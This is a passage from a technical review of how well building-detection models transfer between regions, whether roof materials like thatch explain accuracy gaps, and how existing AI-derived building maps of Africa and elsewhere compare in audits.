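| Floods, India | 51–72% | – |
| Floods, United States | 61–93% | – |
| Hurricane Florence | 53–76% | 25–61% |
| Hurricane Michael | 57–66% | 47–53% |
| Hurricane Harvey | 75–86% | 71–81% |
| Hurricane Matthew | 64–78% | 52–77% |

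Every detector lost accuracy in every comparison. The drops between hurricanes on one continent are about as large as those between India and the United States, so distance alone does not explain the losses. GLIP and Grounding DINO usually lost the least. For the American floods, their accuracy dropped by 61 and 65 per cent, while that of the other four detectors dropped by 86 to 93 per cent. Their broad earlier training therefore seems to help, though these two detectors also differ from the rest in design.

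The percentage drops for climate zones are calculated from low starting scores. Mask R-CNN, for example, fell from 7.3 to 3.7 in the tropical column, a drop of 49 per cent. A detector that performs this poorly in the zone where it was trained is a poor guide to how much a good one would lose elsewhere. The detectors also had to identify objects other than buildings. Al-Emadi and colleagues found that naming objects wrongly was the main cause of the drop for detectors trained in the tropical zone and tested in the arid zone. A detector that looks only for buildings can't make that mistake, although it can still miss a building or mark empty ground.

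It is also unclear which baseline the percentages use. The tables arrange the results by target region, which suggests that the baseline is the score of a model trained there, but the accompanying text describes it as the detector's score in its own source region. In the flood tests, Faster R-CNN scored 4.5 when trained and tested in India and 25.5 when trained and tested in the United States. When it was trained in one country and tested in the other, it scored 1.3 in one direction and 1.8 in the other. Whichever score belongs to which direction, the model trained abroad scored at least 60 per cent lower than the local model in India and at least 93 per cent lower in the United States.

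GLIP scored 6.7 when trained and tested in India and 30.7 when trained and tested in the United States. Its two cross-country scores were 3.3 and 11.9, and the conclusion depends on which model got which score. If the American model scored 11.9 in India, it beat the Indian model there. The arrangement of the tables makes it more likely that the American model scored 3.3 in India and the Indian model scored 11.9 in the United States, in which case local training was better in both countries.

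These figures also show that a model's score in its home region can be a misleading baseline. Faster R-CNN's American model scored about 24 points lower in India than at home, but the model trained and tested in India also scored 21 points below the American model's home score. Most of the drop would therefore have remained with Indian training data, at least with as few examples as this test had. Some of the 21 points may reflect the amount of training data rather than the difficulty of the Indian test, because the Indian training set contained about 20,000 buildings and the American one about 31,000.

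Training on several sources helped almost everywhere. GLIP, for instance, scored 19.0 on Hurricane Florence after training on one other hurricane and 30.7 after training on three. The multi-source training sets were both larger and more varied, so this comparison does not show which difference mattered.

### Tests with small losses

In *On the Robustness and Generalization Ability of Building Footprint Extraction*, Sakeena, Stumpe and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller drop in performance between continents. They used images with 30 cm pixels from 16 European and eight North American cities to test Mask R-CNN and SegNet, which labels pixels much as a U-Net does. The table gives SegNet's pixel-level F1.

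| Trained on | Tested in North America | Tested in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Europe | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The North American model scored 0.04 higher in Europe than at home, but 0.07 lower than the European model did there, so whether it lost performance depends on the baseline. In North America, the European model beat the local one by 0.09, probably because it was trained on more data (340 image tiles, compared with 209). Against a stronger local model, the European model might have shown a loss too. Mask R-CNN's four scores were all between 0.67 and 0.71.

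In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Sakeena and colleagues wrote that testing on unseen cities usually lowered scores by only a few percentage points, whereas an earlier study of solar panels had found larger losses. One reviewer objected that the two networks were old and performed well below newer ones. The scores are therefore limited evidence about the best detectors available in 2023, but the networks' age and weaker performance do not explain why they transferred so well between these cities. The more important limit is that every city was in Europe or North America, so the result does not extend to villages of thatched houses or dense informal settlements.

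In *Building Coverage Estimation with Low-resolution Remote Sensing Imagery*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested models on African countries left out of training. Their model takes a square of 50 by 50 pixels, each 10 metres across, and estimates how many of the pixels contain buildings; it does not outline the buildings. For each test, they trained it on 15,000 squares from Africa, excluding the test country.

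The paper's text gives an R² of up to 0.962 with the test regions removed, but that figure appears in none of its tables, which list 0.915 for Kenya, 0.844 for Rwanda and 0.568 for Uganda. Only Rwanda has a local baseline, a model trained there that had an R² of 0.938 and an average error of 28 pixels per square. The model trained on the rest of Africa had an average error of 42. Training elsewhere made the average error about 50 per cent larger, even though the R² still looks high.

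The labels for both the training countries and the held-out country, Kenya, come from Google's Open Buildings map, which is itself a model's output. This weakens the test because the training and test labels can share the same errors. If Google's detector misses thatched houses in Kenya as well as in the training countries, the new model learns to leave them out and is scored as correct when it does so in Kenya.

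A second test by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring a model trained on Africa against human labels. Its R² was 0.84 to 0.87 in Uganda, Zambia and Ghana. Outside Africa, it was 0.71 in Mexico, 0.80 in Peru and 0.97 in Brazil, so the model did better in Brazil than in any of the three African countries. However, the test used only one tile of 4 by 4 kilometres per country, which could easily be unrepresentative of the country as a whole.

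A model can also get the number of building pixels right while putting some of them in the wrong place. If a square has 100 building pixels and the model misses 30 of them but wrongly marks 30 others, its total is still correct, but its IoU is only 70 / 130 = 0.54. Errors can also cancel out between squares. In Mexico, the estimated share of ground covered by buildings across the whole tile was off by just 0.36 percentage points, even though R² was the lowest of the six countries. Such errors may not matter for estimating how built-up a district is, but they would matter to a vaccination team looking for particular houses.

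Two tests from 2026 also found good transfer with coarse images. In one, Romaszewski and colleagues applied their Warsaw model to Wrocław, a city with a different building history and a milder climate. The model reached an IoU of 0.468 and an F1 of 0.638, about the same as around Warsaw. Both cities are in Poland and the images come from the same satellites, so several of the usual differences between regions are absent. The test also has no model trained on Wrocław for comparison. If Wrocław's buildings are easier to detect at this resolution, that could have offset a loss in accuracy from the shift between cities.

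*GeoFormer* (2026) used a model to estimate building height and ground coverage in Suwon, a South Korean city outside the model's training data. The typical error (root mean square) was 3.6 metres for height and 0.126 for coverage. The height error is substantial given that buildings in South Korea average about 10 metres, though the paper presents both results as strong. Without a model trained in Suwon for comparison, we can't tell how much of the error came from training the model elsewhere.

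### What could explain the different results

Differences in imagery are one likely reason. Sakeena and colleagues also tested SegNet across image collections. When trained on their own collection of cities, it scored an F1 of 0.43 on Inria, a collection of aerial photographs. A SegNet trained on Inria scored 0.61, so the loss was 30 per cent, even though both collections have 30 cm pixels and include Vienna. On a third collection, with pixels of 5 to 9 cm, it scored 0.43, against 0.84 for a SegNet trained on that collection, a loss of 49 per cent. Moving from North America to Europe within a single collection had lowered its score by less than 10 per cent. Changing the image collection could therefore reduce SegNet's accuracy more than changing the continent, which makes the change of satellite between Atlanta and Las Vegas look more serious.

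Mask R-CNN did not follow this pattern. On both test sets, the version trained on the other collection outscored the locally trained one, by 0.08 and 0.13. The local versions scored below 0.50, so the lack of a drop may again be due more to weak local models than to robust transfer.

Datasets usually also differ in how they were labeled. Nachmany and Alemohammad cite an experiment in Las Vegas in which a road model trained on expert labels scored 0.71 and one trained on OpenStreetMap labels scored 0.59. The source of the labels made a difference of 0.12 within a single city. A cross-region test that uses official outlines in one country and volunteers' outlines in another could include a loss of this size, which researchers could wrongly attribute to geography.

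Building type may matter more than continent. When Sakeena and colleagues trained SegNet on areas of sparse, detached houses and tested it on city blocks, it scored 0.61, while a model trained on blocks scored 0.81. The training and test cities were the same, so a change of region did not cause this 0.20 gap. In cities that neither model had seen, the scores were 0.55 and 0.77. A model could therefore transfer fairly well between continents with a similar mix of blocks, houses and warehouses, while one trained only on suburbs might fail in the centre of the same city. *Synthetic Data Matters* (2025) also attributes poor transfer to differences in building types, urban layout and green space.

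More varied training images should help for the same reason, if they include the types of building found in the target region. The Atlanta model was trained on one city and the European SegNet on 16. Nachmany and Alemohammad mention a model for mapping power lines in Pakistan that, even within that country, made more errors on types of terrain that were rare in its training data.

*FOTBCD* gives mixed evidence on whether geographically varied training data helps models transfer. Its dataset of building changes covers all of France. Models trained on two geographically narrower datasets, LEVIR-CD+ and WHU-CD, scored IoUs of 0.30 and 0.34 on the French images. The model trained on the French data scored 0.70 on WHU-CD, about twice the score in the opposite direction, but only 0.30 on LEVIR-CD+, no better than in the opposite direction. The datasets also differ in imagery and labelling, so geography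 may not explain all of the differences in score.

*FOTBCD* describes its results as evidence of geographic shift, but a cleaner test would use the same kind of imagery for training and testing. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), mainly a shadow-detection benchmark, includes such a test for buildings, using Inria images of Austin, Chicago and Vienna, all with 30 cm pixels. Each round trains a model on two of the cities and tests it on the third. The paper's upper baseline, a mean IoU of 0.74 to 0.81 depending on the city, indicates that the networks had enough data to learn the task.

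In this test, performance dropped mainly on buildings rather than background. Models marked too few building pixels in the held-out city, and the raw scores behind those decisions became weaker. The same happened with shadows, which suggests that such models generally miss objects when moved between cities. The test covered only three cities, all in wealthy countries, so it cannot show how large the effect would be for mud or thatched houses.

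A regional gap can also appear in models that use lidar instead of photographs. Aircraft collect this data with a laser that measures the position and height of points on roofs and the ground. *PCFootprint* (2026) presents 33,000 tiles of lidar data and reports that models extracting building footprints from them did worse in geographically separate regions. It attributes this to differences in geometry between places, though differences in how the surveys collected their points could contribute. If geometry is responsible, a model could fail on round or tightly packed houses even when roof colour and texture have no effect.

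## Does roof material cause the gap?

Photographs, unlike lidar points, record a roof's colour and texture, which depend on its material. But it is hard to tell how much of the regional gap comes from material, because thatched houses also tend to be smaller than metal-roofed ones and often stand on different ground.

### What each kind of roof looks like

The table describes how six kinds of roof typically look in a colour image. Individual roofs vary with age, paint and the angle of the sun.

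| Roof | Colour and brightness | Edges and texture | Hard to see against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal sheet | Bright when new, brown when rusty | Straight edges, smooth surface | Bare soil, once rusty |
| Thatch | Straw-coloured, greyer with age | Soft outline, rough surface | Dry grass and brush |
| Mud | Colour of the local soil | Flat, few sharp edges | Bare ground |
| Concrete | Pale to medium grey | Flat, straight edges | Paved yards and roads |
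| Tile | Often orange or red, sometimes dark grey | Ridge line, one slope brighter than the other | Red soil |
| Planted | Green in the growing season | Texture of plants, blurred edges | Lawns and trees |

Each of these materials is easy to see in some places. New metal sheet, the brightest of them, can reflect the sun almost like a mirror, so its brightness also depends on where the sun and the camera are. The entry for tile fits the pitched roofs in *Fine-Grained Building Classification in Rural Areas Based on GF-7 Data* (2025), which had a distinct ridge line and were usually orange, though some older ones were dark grey.

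Thatch is dried grass or palm. *Generating Material Maps to Map Informal Settlements*, by Helber, Gram-Hansen and colleagues (2018), describes its spectrum (how much light it reflects at each wavelength) as similar to that of dry vegetation. The evidence is thin, though, because they trained their classifier on Sentinel-2 pixels with only 11 examples of each material, and the labels came from a survey that asked people in Africa what their roofs were made of. The survey's publishers had shifted the coordinates slightly to protect privacy, and some points fell on plain vegetation. Helber and colleagues filtered out bad points, but a 10-metre pixel over a small hut is still mostly ground. Some of the signal they attributed to thatch may therefore have come from grass on the ground.

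Roofs also stand out more in some seasons than in others. Romaszewski and colleagues compared the spectrum of a roof near Warsaw with that of deciduous forest in March, July and October. The roof changed little, but in July the forest reflected far more near-infrared light, which living leaves reflect strongly. Sentinel-2 records near-infrared light, unlike an ordinary colour camera. A thatched house should therefore be fairly easy to pick out among green crops, especially in infrared, but it is probably much harder to find in the dry season, when the grass around it has turned to straw.

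### Recorded failures in Sentinel-2 models

Sirko, Brempong and colleagues (2024), in *High-Resolution Building and Road Detection from Sentinel-2*, describe a Google model that combines up to 32 Sentinel-2 images of the same place. They trained it to reproduce the output of a second model that uses 50 cm images. In one example scene, lighter roofs received higher confidence scores than darker ones, so a fixed threshold would remove dark roofs first. In other scenes, the model performs poorly on small buildings among trees and on buildings in a desert. They warn that emergency responders could overlook settlements of very small buildings made of natural materials, but they don't report separate scores for size and material.

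If darker roofing lowered confidence across whole regions, the threshold that gives the best outlines should differ between regions. In this model it barely differs, at 0.34 for the African test images, 0.34 for South and Southeast Asia and 0.37 for Latin America. However, the model was trained on images from all over the world, so this is not evidence about a model used in a region it has no data from.

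In July 2026, Romaszewski and colleagues reported a different failure. Their model missed the Copernicus Science Centre in Warsaw, which has plants on its roof, in an image from August 2023. In an image from the same day, it detected plastic greenhouse tunnels, although the training set contained none. The tunnels stood out from their surroundings and the planted roof did not. This suggests that contrast with the ground can matter more than whether the training set included the material, but these are two hand-picked examples.

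### Metal and thatch in one Mozambican city

*Nacala-Roof-Material* allows a fairer comparison because it covers many roofs of different materials in the same place. A drone photographed three informal settlements in Nacala, on the coast of Mozambique, in late 2021, at about 4.4 cm per pixel. A Mozambican organisation, #MapeandoMeuBairro, outlined 17,954 buildings and recorded each one's roof as metal sheet, thatch, asbestos, concrete or missing. The data were collected to estimate malaria risk, which is higher in thatched houses.

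The researchers divided two of the settlements into squares 225 metres wide and assigned the squares to training, validation and test sets, each with a similar mix of roofs. They kept the whole third settlement for testing.

They tried two ways of finding and classifying the roofs. In the two-stage method, one network marks buildings regardless of roof type. DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network, then converts the area around each building into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier picks the roof type from the numbers that correspond to the roof itself. In the end-to-end method, a single network finds each building and assigns its roof type at the same time. The table gives average precision for a standard U-Net under both methods. A detection counts as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5 and the roof type is right.

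| Roof | Labelled buildings | Test squares, two-stage | Test squares, end-to-end | Third settlement, two-stage | Third settlement, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal sheet | 9,776 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Thatch | 6,428 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| No roof | 1,010 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Asbestos | 566 | 0.50 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Concrete | 174 | 0.51 | 0.50 | – | – |

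The models scored higher on thatch than on metal in the test squares, and about the same on both in the third settlement. Having to name the material can only make a detection harder to get right, so these models must have been good at finding thatched houses. If such scores held elsewhere, we would expect no drop in score in a town with more thatch, based on the earlier arithmetic on the material mix.

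The low scores for concrete and asbestos are harder to interpret, because a model can find a building and still mislabel its roof. Under the two-stage method, another detector, YOLOv8, on average missed 122 of the 2,527 buildings in the test squares and gave the wrong roof type to 143 of the 2,405 it found. The paper does not break down the missed buildings by material. It attributes the trouble with concrete partly to its resemblance to concreted ground, but concrete was also the rarest class, with 1 per cent of the labels.

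Accuracy on concrete roofs also depended on the model, not only on the roofs' appearance. The two-stage U-Net had a pixel-level IoU of 0.17 for concrete, while the best end-to-end model, built on DINOv2, reached 0.77 on the same images. Both scored about 0.5 when counted by building. The DINOv2 model may have done better on a few large roofs that contain most of the concrete pixels.

These results show that thatch is not inherently hard to detect, at least in sharp images and with thousands of thatched houses to learn from, but not how well a model trained only on metal roofs would detect thatched ones. A hut 4 metres across is also about 90 pixels wide in these images, compared with eight in a satellite image at 50 cm per pixel. Non-exhaustive searches up to October 2026 found no later paper that uses the dataset.

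### Caribbean roofs on known buildings

In *AI-Derived Structural Building Intelligence for Urban Resilience*, Tingzon, Toriumi and Gevaert (2025) classified roofs in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines to help the government plan for hurricanes. They used satellite images with pixels of 32 to 54 cm, closer to the images used for ordinary building maps. Three mapping specialists labelled 3,243 buildings by pitch (gable, hip, flat or no roof) and by material (healthy metal, irregular metal, concrete or incomplete).

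The researchers took building locations from Microsoft's footprint map and cropped the image around each one, so the models only had to classify the roof, not find the building. The test therefore excluded any house missing from Microsoft's map. The finished map assigns healthy metal roofs to 84 per cent of the country's 43,061 footprints, but if Microsoft's detector missed some kinds of roof more than others, the share among all the country's buildings would be different.

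The study compared two approaches. In the first, a geospatial foundation model, a network pretrained on satellite images from around the world, turned each image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned the roof types from those numbers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned whole networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Fine-tuning did better, with a best F1 of 0.858 for pitch and 0.835 for material, compared with 0.748 and 0.700 for the first approach. This suggests that general features from worldwide images were not enough to tell these roofs apart without further training. It does not show that pretraining on satellite images is worse than pretraining on everyday photographs, because Tingzon and colleagues did not fine-tune the foundation models.

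They then added 10,399 labelled buildings from Saint Lucia and Dominica to the data and tested again on Saint Vincent. The table gives F1 for the five networks they fine-tuned. ConvNeXt and ViT are common network designs.

| Network | Pitch, local data | Pitch, three countries | Material, local data | Material, three countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-small | 0.838 | 0.874 | 0.822 | 0.827 |
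| ConvNeXt-base | 0.858 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-large | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.835 | 0.813 |
| ViT-base | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.804 |
| ViT-large | 0.795 | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.802 |

The extra data raised the pitch score for four of the five networks. For material, two scores rose and three fell, and the best score dropped from 0.835 to 0.827. One or two buildings could account for that drop, because the score is an F1 averaged over four roof types and the test set probably contained only about 30 incomplete roofs.

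Tingzon and colleagues suggest that data from neighbouring countries did not help with roof material because the mix of materials differs between countries. Healthy metal makes up 73 per cent of the labels in Saint Vincent, 58 per cent in Saint Lucia and 31 per cent in Dominica. But the mix of roof pitches also differs, and the pitch scores still improved. Buildings without roofs, for example, are 4 per cent of the labels in Saint Vincent and 19 per cent in Dominica. The images from the neighbouring countries also came from aircraft and drones, and the researchers reduced their resolution to match. This change leaves the shape of a gable intact but may alter the colour and shine of metal. The difference in cameras could therefore explain the lack of improvement on material as easily as the difference in roofs could.

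### A test that would isolate material

To test whether material causes the gap, a study would need houses with different roofs but the same size, spacing and surroundings, photographed by the same camera. It would also need a local model as a baseline, trained where the material is common, alongside a source model trained where it is rare. For thatch and metal, the quantity of interest is:

effect of unfamiliar thatch = (local − source recall on thatch) − (local − source recall on metal)

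Suppose the local model finds 85 per cent of thatched houses and 90 per cent of metal-roofed ones, while the source-trained model finds 50 and 80 per cent. The effect is (0.85 − 0.50) − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.25. The source-trained model's recall is 0.30 lower on thatch than on metal. Of that difference, 0.05 would remain even with local training, and the other 0.25 comes from unfamiliarity with thatch.

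A literature search found no study that does this. The search was brief, so one may exist.

The Nacala images would suit this test. A researcher could train one model only on metal-roofed houses and another on both metal-roofed and thatched houses, then compare them on houses of both types with similar floor areas and distances to their neighbours. The metal-only model's training would have to ignore the pixels of thatched houses. Counting those pixels as empty ground would teach the model to reject thatch, which is a different problem from having no training examples of it. Repeating the test with the images reduced to 50 cm resolution would show whether the result also applies to satellite maps.

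Google's results give some indirect evidence that unfamiliarity matters. The model that supplied the training labels for its Sentinel-2 system was trained on extra data from areas where earlier versions did badly. On a set of African places chosen because earlier models had failed there, it reached a mean IoU of 85.2 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent on the general African set. So 50 cm images apparently show enough detail to detect buildings in these places. But Google also changed the network and the training method, and the paper doesn't say whether the earlier failures came from materials, sizes or something else.

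### Size, density and background

Building size can produce a large difference in accuracy even within one region. Romaszewski and colleagues tested their models on eight areas around Warsaw, using the same satellite and the same source of labels. The median IoU was between 0.49 and 0.53 in the industrial area and the three dense residential or central areas, and between 0.28 and 0.34 in the four suburban and rural areas, where most buildings are small. Size may not explain the whole difference, because roofing may also differ between these areas and the study did not record it.

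Part of the effect comes from edges, which make up a larger share of a small building. In one image, the Warsaw model detected 70 per cent of buildings' interior pixels but only 44 per cent of those in the outermost ring. At those rates, regardless of roof material, it would detect 47 per cent of a square house three output pixels (about 9 metres) across and 65 per cent of a hall 21 pixels (60 metres) across.

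Google's researchers varied pixel size, which has much the same effect as changing the size of every building. They trained models on 50 cm images blurred to coarser resolutions. Mean IoU fell from 85.5 per cent at 50 cm to 84.8 at 1 metre, 78.1 at 4 metres and 67.4 at 10 metres. The roofs were the same throughout, so a model could do worse on small thatched houses just because they are small.

Density also causes errors when the materials are familiar. *Building and Road Recognition in Dense Urban Informal Settlements* (Long, Liu and Cao, 2026) presents images of 126 urban villages in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, which are old villages that have become crowded districts inside the city. Most buildings in such places are concrete and brick, not thatch, yet current models still struggled with the extremely dense layouts. This difficulty arose within one region, but it could become a regional gap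 when a model trained on detached houses is used in such a district, much as SegNet lost accuracy between detached houses and city blocks in the European and North American tests.

The effects of density and material are easier to separate in the Nacala results. One version of the U-Net also predicts each roof's interior, excluding a 10-pixel margin, which helps it separate roofs that touch. Its two-stage form labelled building pixels no better than the standard U-Net (both had an IoU of 0.895), but it found 2,384 buildings in the test squares, while the standard model found 2,323. Average precision rose by 0.03 for metal and 0.02 for thatch. The standard model was therefore missing buildings of both materials because it merged neighbours.

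Background is harder to separate from roof material as an explanation, because contrast depends on both the roof and the ground, as with the sand-coloured roofs around Timbuktu. In another invented example, a model finds 90 per cent of metal roofs on any ground, 85 per cent of thatched roofs among green fields and 45 per cent of thatched roofs in dry grass. Replacing thatch with metal would raise recall by 5 percentage points in the green fields and by 45 in the dry grass. The effect of thatch depends on the background here, so a study in only one landscape could make material look either trivial or decisive.

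Researchers could measure this with real houses by photographing the same thatched village in the wet and dry seasons. The roofs, house sizes and layout would stay nearly the same while the ground changed colour. If recall fell sharply in the dry season, that would point to contrast, and mapmakers could choose images from greener months. If recall stayed low all year, they would instead need sharper images or more thatched houses in the training data.

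## Audits of the building maps now in use

Most people who need to know where buildings are use a finished map, not a detector. An audit compares such a map with another map or with a reference, usually outlines drawn by hand. Auditors cannot change one factor at a time, as experimenters can, because the mapmakers have already trained the detector and chosen the images. Auditors measure the error that a user of the map would face, including errors from old images or a badly chosen threshold.

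### Google's Open Buildings

Google released the first version of Open Buildings in 2021, with 516 million footprints in Africa. It is the best documented of the large maps, because Sirko and colleagues described its training data, labelling rules and weaknesses. They ran their detector on images covering 19.4 million square kilometres, or 64 per cent of the continent's land. Many places appeared in several images, so the detector initially produced 36 billion outlines. A program then grouped overlapping outlines and kept the best from each group, based on confidence score and image quality.

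The Open Buildings training set had 99,902 images with 1.67 million labelled buildings. All were from Africa, and coverage was densest in the east and west. The regional gaps in Open Buildings are therefore between parts of Africa that supplied many training images and parts that supplied few, rather than between continents.

The researchers picked 47 test regions with a mix of countryside, towns and cities, including informal settlements and refugee camps, because random locations would mostly have shown empty land. The 1,920 test images contain 80,672 buildings, or 42 per image, compared with 17 per image in the training set. Much of Africa is far emptier than the test regions. Based on the earlier arithmetic on prevalence shift, precision in those emptier areas is probably lower than in the test.

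The labelling rules also affect how the model treats thatch. Labellers marked the houses in a family compound but ignored small outbuildings such as grain stores. They also left out any ring of walls with a shadow inside, which they took for an open enclosure. They therefore treated a thatched granary as background even when it stood beside a thatched house they had marked as a building, though the two may differ in little but size. A model trained on such labels could learn to give low scores to small thatched roofs, and so miss houses where people live in huts the size of a granary. Sirko and colleagues did not test for this.

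They did look into why some test regions scored badly, and they explain four of them:

| Region | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Tuelo, Sierra Leone | Labellers had missed some isolated buildings |
| Macia, Mozambique | Labellers had missed some isolated buildings |
| Cairo, Egypt | The model split large buildings into several pieces |
| Timbuktu, Mali | Roofs had little contrast with the sand |

Only the Timbuktu result is clearly about how the roofs look. In Tuelo and Macia, the scoring counted real buildings the model found as errors when they were missing from the reference, so the model's true precision there was higher than its score.

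The researchers also used self-training for the final model. They first trained a "teacher" model on the labelled images, then used it to score every pixel in a much larger set of unlabelled ones. They trained a "student" model to reproduce those scores, and the student could then act as the teacher for the next round. The scores were soft labels, so a pixel the teacher rated 0.7 kept that value instead of being labelled simply "building". Mean average precision rose by 0.057, from about 0.60. Precision improved in rural areas, towns, cities and camps, mainly at settings that find most of the buildings.

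A student model can learn from a teacher model's guesses, probably in part because the program altered the colours and orientation of the images during training, which makes it harder for the student to rely on accidental details. Some satellite images have black areas where the picture ends, and the first teacher missed buildings next to them because of faulty labels. The researchers blacked out random parts of images during self-training, and the resulting student no longer had this problem.

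Self-training is less likely to help with houses that the teacher model failed to detect. The researchers used their best model to filter 100 million unlabelled images, more than 90 per cent of them without buildings, down to 8.7 million. Only about a ninth of the remaining images had no buildings, so the filter kept roughly one in a hundred of the images that looked empty to the model. A village in which the model detected nothing would have counted as empty and probably been removed. The labelled images also came from Africa, so the gain of 0.057 does not show how much self-training would help in a region without labels.

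### A separate threshold for each part of the map

Sirko and colleagues estimated separate confidence thresholds for different parts of the continent because the same score was more reliable in some places than in others. They used 0.9 million images left over from quality checks at Google Maps. Each image was centred on one detection, and a person had judged whether it was a building. About one in eight was something else, such as a rock or a patch of vegetation.

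The researchers weighted these images so that their density matched the finished map's. They then divided Africa into cells several hundred kilometres across and calculated, for each cell, the thresholds above which 80, 85 and 90 per cent of detections would be correct. A user who wants 90 per cent precision can look up the threshold for the relevant cell.

These thresholds control precision, but their effect on recall is unknown. Every image in the sample is centred on a detection, so the sample cannot show which buildings the model missed. Suppose the map of one cell contains 500 metal-roofed houses with scores near 0.9, 300 thatched houses with scores near 0.65 and 100 rocks with scores near 0.65. Precision is 800 / 900 = 0.89, just short of the target. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the rocks and brings precision to 1.00, but it also removes all 300 thatched houses. A cell of this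 size can also contain both a desert and a river valley, where the best thresholds may differ.

Many users instead apply one threshold everywhere. *High Spatial Resolution Building Characteristics for the Global South*, for example, uses only the map's detections that score above 0.75.

Google has since extended the map from Africa to South Asia, South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. It published version 2 in 2022 and ran the detector for version 3 in May 2023. Its *Open Buildings* page now lists 1.8 billion detections over 58 million square kilometres. A separate product, Open Buildings Temporal, uses Sentinel-2 images to estimate where buildings stood, how many there were and how tall they were in each year from 2016 to 2023. The 2021 test results apply to an older model and only to Africa, so they are a poor guide to the current map's accuracy in places such as Bangladesh or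 Peru.

### Where maps of Africa disagree

Hand-drawn outlines cover only a small part of Africa, so several studies compare the maps with one another. *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* (2025) compares Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's maps in 44 African countries. It finds that geographic and socio-economic factors considerably affect how well the maps agree, with great variation between countries.

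An earlier version of the study (Sekara, Martini and colleagues, 2024) covered 42 countries. Its third map was GRID3, which was made for government and humanitarian planning. The published study uses Microsoft's map instead. The figures below come from the earlier version, and the figures for the comparison with Microsoft's map may differ.

Sekara and colleagues divided each country into cells of about 100 by 100 metres and recorded whether each map showed the cell as settled. They measured the overlap between two maps as the intersection over union (IoU) of their settled cells, and where a country had three maps, they averaged the overlap of the three pairs. The overlap averaged 0.43 across all countries and ranged from 0.23 in Somalia to 0.62 in Lesotho. It could vary even more within a country. In Mozambique, it was 0.87 in the capital, Maputo, and 0.12 in Cabo Delgado, the country's poorest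 region.

Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. GRID3 outlines whole settlements, including the ground between houses, so it always marks more cells than the other two. If one map marks 1,000 cells and another marks 100, their overlap cannot exceed 0.10, even if the larger map includes all 100. Sekara and colleagues calculated this maximum for every country. In Rwanda the overlap was 0.57 out of a possible 0.64, so most of the disagreement was about how much land to count as settled. In Madagascar it was 0.31 out of a possible 0.56, so the maps also placed settlements in different locations.

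Small shifts between the maps explain another part of the disagreement. Doubling the cell size to about 200 metres raised overlap from 0.57 to 0.75 in Rwanda and from 0.45 to 0.64 in Burundi. But in Djibouti and Gabon, large disagreements remained even with cells 3 kilometres wide, which is far too wide for misplaced outlines to be the cause.

Sekara and colleagues used logistic regression to find out what predicts agreement, fitting it to 108 million cells in the 37 countries that all three maps cover. All three maps agreed that a cell was settled in 24 per cent of cases. The table gives each factor's odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of agreement. Settlement types are compared with suburban areas.

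| Factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Relative wealth, one standard deviation higher | 1.57 |
| Very sparse countryside | 0.62 |
| Sparse countryside | 0.91 |
| Densely populated rural area | 1.22 |
| Dense urban cluster | 1.25 |
| Urban centre | 1.17 |

For a typical cell, an odds ratio of 1.57 raises the chance of agreement from 24 to about 33 per cent. Night-time brightness made little difference once the model included the other factors. Even with all the factors, the model predicted agreement poorly. Its balanced accuracy in countries left out of the fitting was 0.615, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so whether the maps agree in a given cell depends mostly on things other than wealth and settlement type.

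The effect of density may come partly from how the comparison works. A cell counts as settled if a map shows at least one building there, which is more likely when the cell contains many buildings. Suppose two maps each find half of all buildings, independently of each other. Of the cells with one building, 25 per cent appear as settled on both maps and 75 per cent on at least one, so the overlap is 0.33. Of the cells with five buildings, each map marks 97 per cent, and the overlap is 0.94. The maps agree much better in the crowded cells, although they miss half of the buildings in both kinds of cell.

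Sekara and colleagues also report that the maps were about three times as likely to agree in densely populated parts of Angola as in the rest of the country. They restate this as an error rate three times as high in the countryside, which does not follow. If, for example, the maps agreed on 30 per cent of dense cells and 10 per cent of sparse ones, they would disagree on 70 and 90 per cent, a ratio of only about 1.3. Disagreement is also not the same as error, since one of the maps may be right.

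### Comparisons of individual outlines

WorldPop, a population-mapping group at the University of Southampton, compared the footprints in four maps in *Building Footprint Data* (Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues): Google's version 2, Microsoft's and OpenStreetMap's data from January 2023, and a commercial map from Ecopia. The overlap between pairs of these maps was generally between 0.40 and 0.60, according to *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026). That is close to the average Sekara and colleagues found, although the two studies used partly different maps.

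In August 2025, Okyere, Lu and Brunn compared Microsoft's building outlines with OpenStreetMap's in five cities around the world in *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality*. The mean IoU ranged from 0.84 in Houston to 0.46 in Caracas. They suggest that the differences could reflect the difficulty of capturing complex or informal areas, and they also found that the distribution of building sizes varied between cities. Both explanations fit Caracas, but the comparison doesn't rule out a simpler one. If volunteers in Houston had copied Microsoft's outlines into OpenStreetMap, the two maps would agree there however accurate they were.

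Maps of the same city can differ much more in the number of buildings they show than in the buildings' shapes. *Narrowing the gap for city building height predictions* compares Google's, Microsoft's and OpenStreetMap's building footprints in Nairobi, Quito and Kathmandu. For Quito, it reports more than 1.1 million buildings covering 101 square kilometres in Google's map, and 64,309 covering 15 square kilometres in OpenStreetMap. In Nairobi, Microsoft's map leaves out the informal settlement of Mukuru, which Google's map includes and OpenStreetMap covers in part.

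Median building size also differs between the maps. It is 55 to 62 square metres in Google's, depending on the city, and 100 to 530 in Microsoft's. Merged neighbours could account for this, since a detector that joins five touching houses of 60 square metres each draws one building of 300. Missing small houses could also raise the median. Either error would mislead a planner who divides total building area by a typical house size, but missing houses would also make the total area too low.

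### Maps against hand-labelled images

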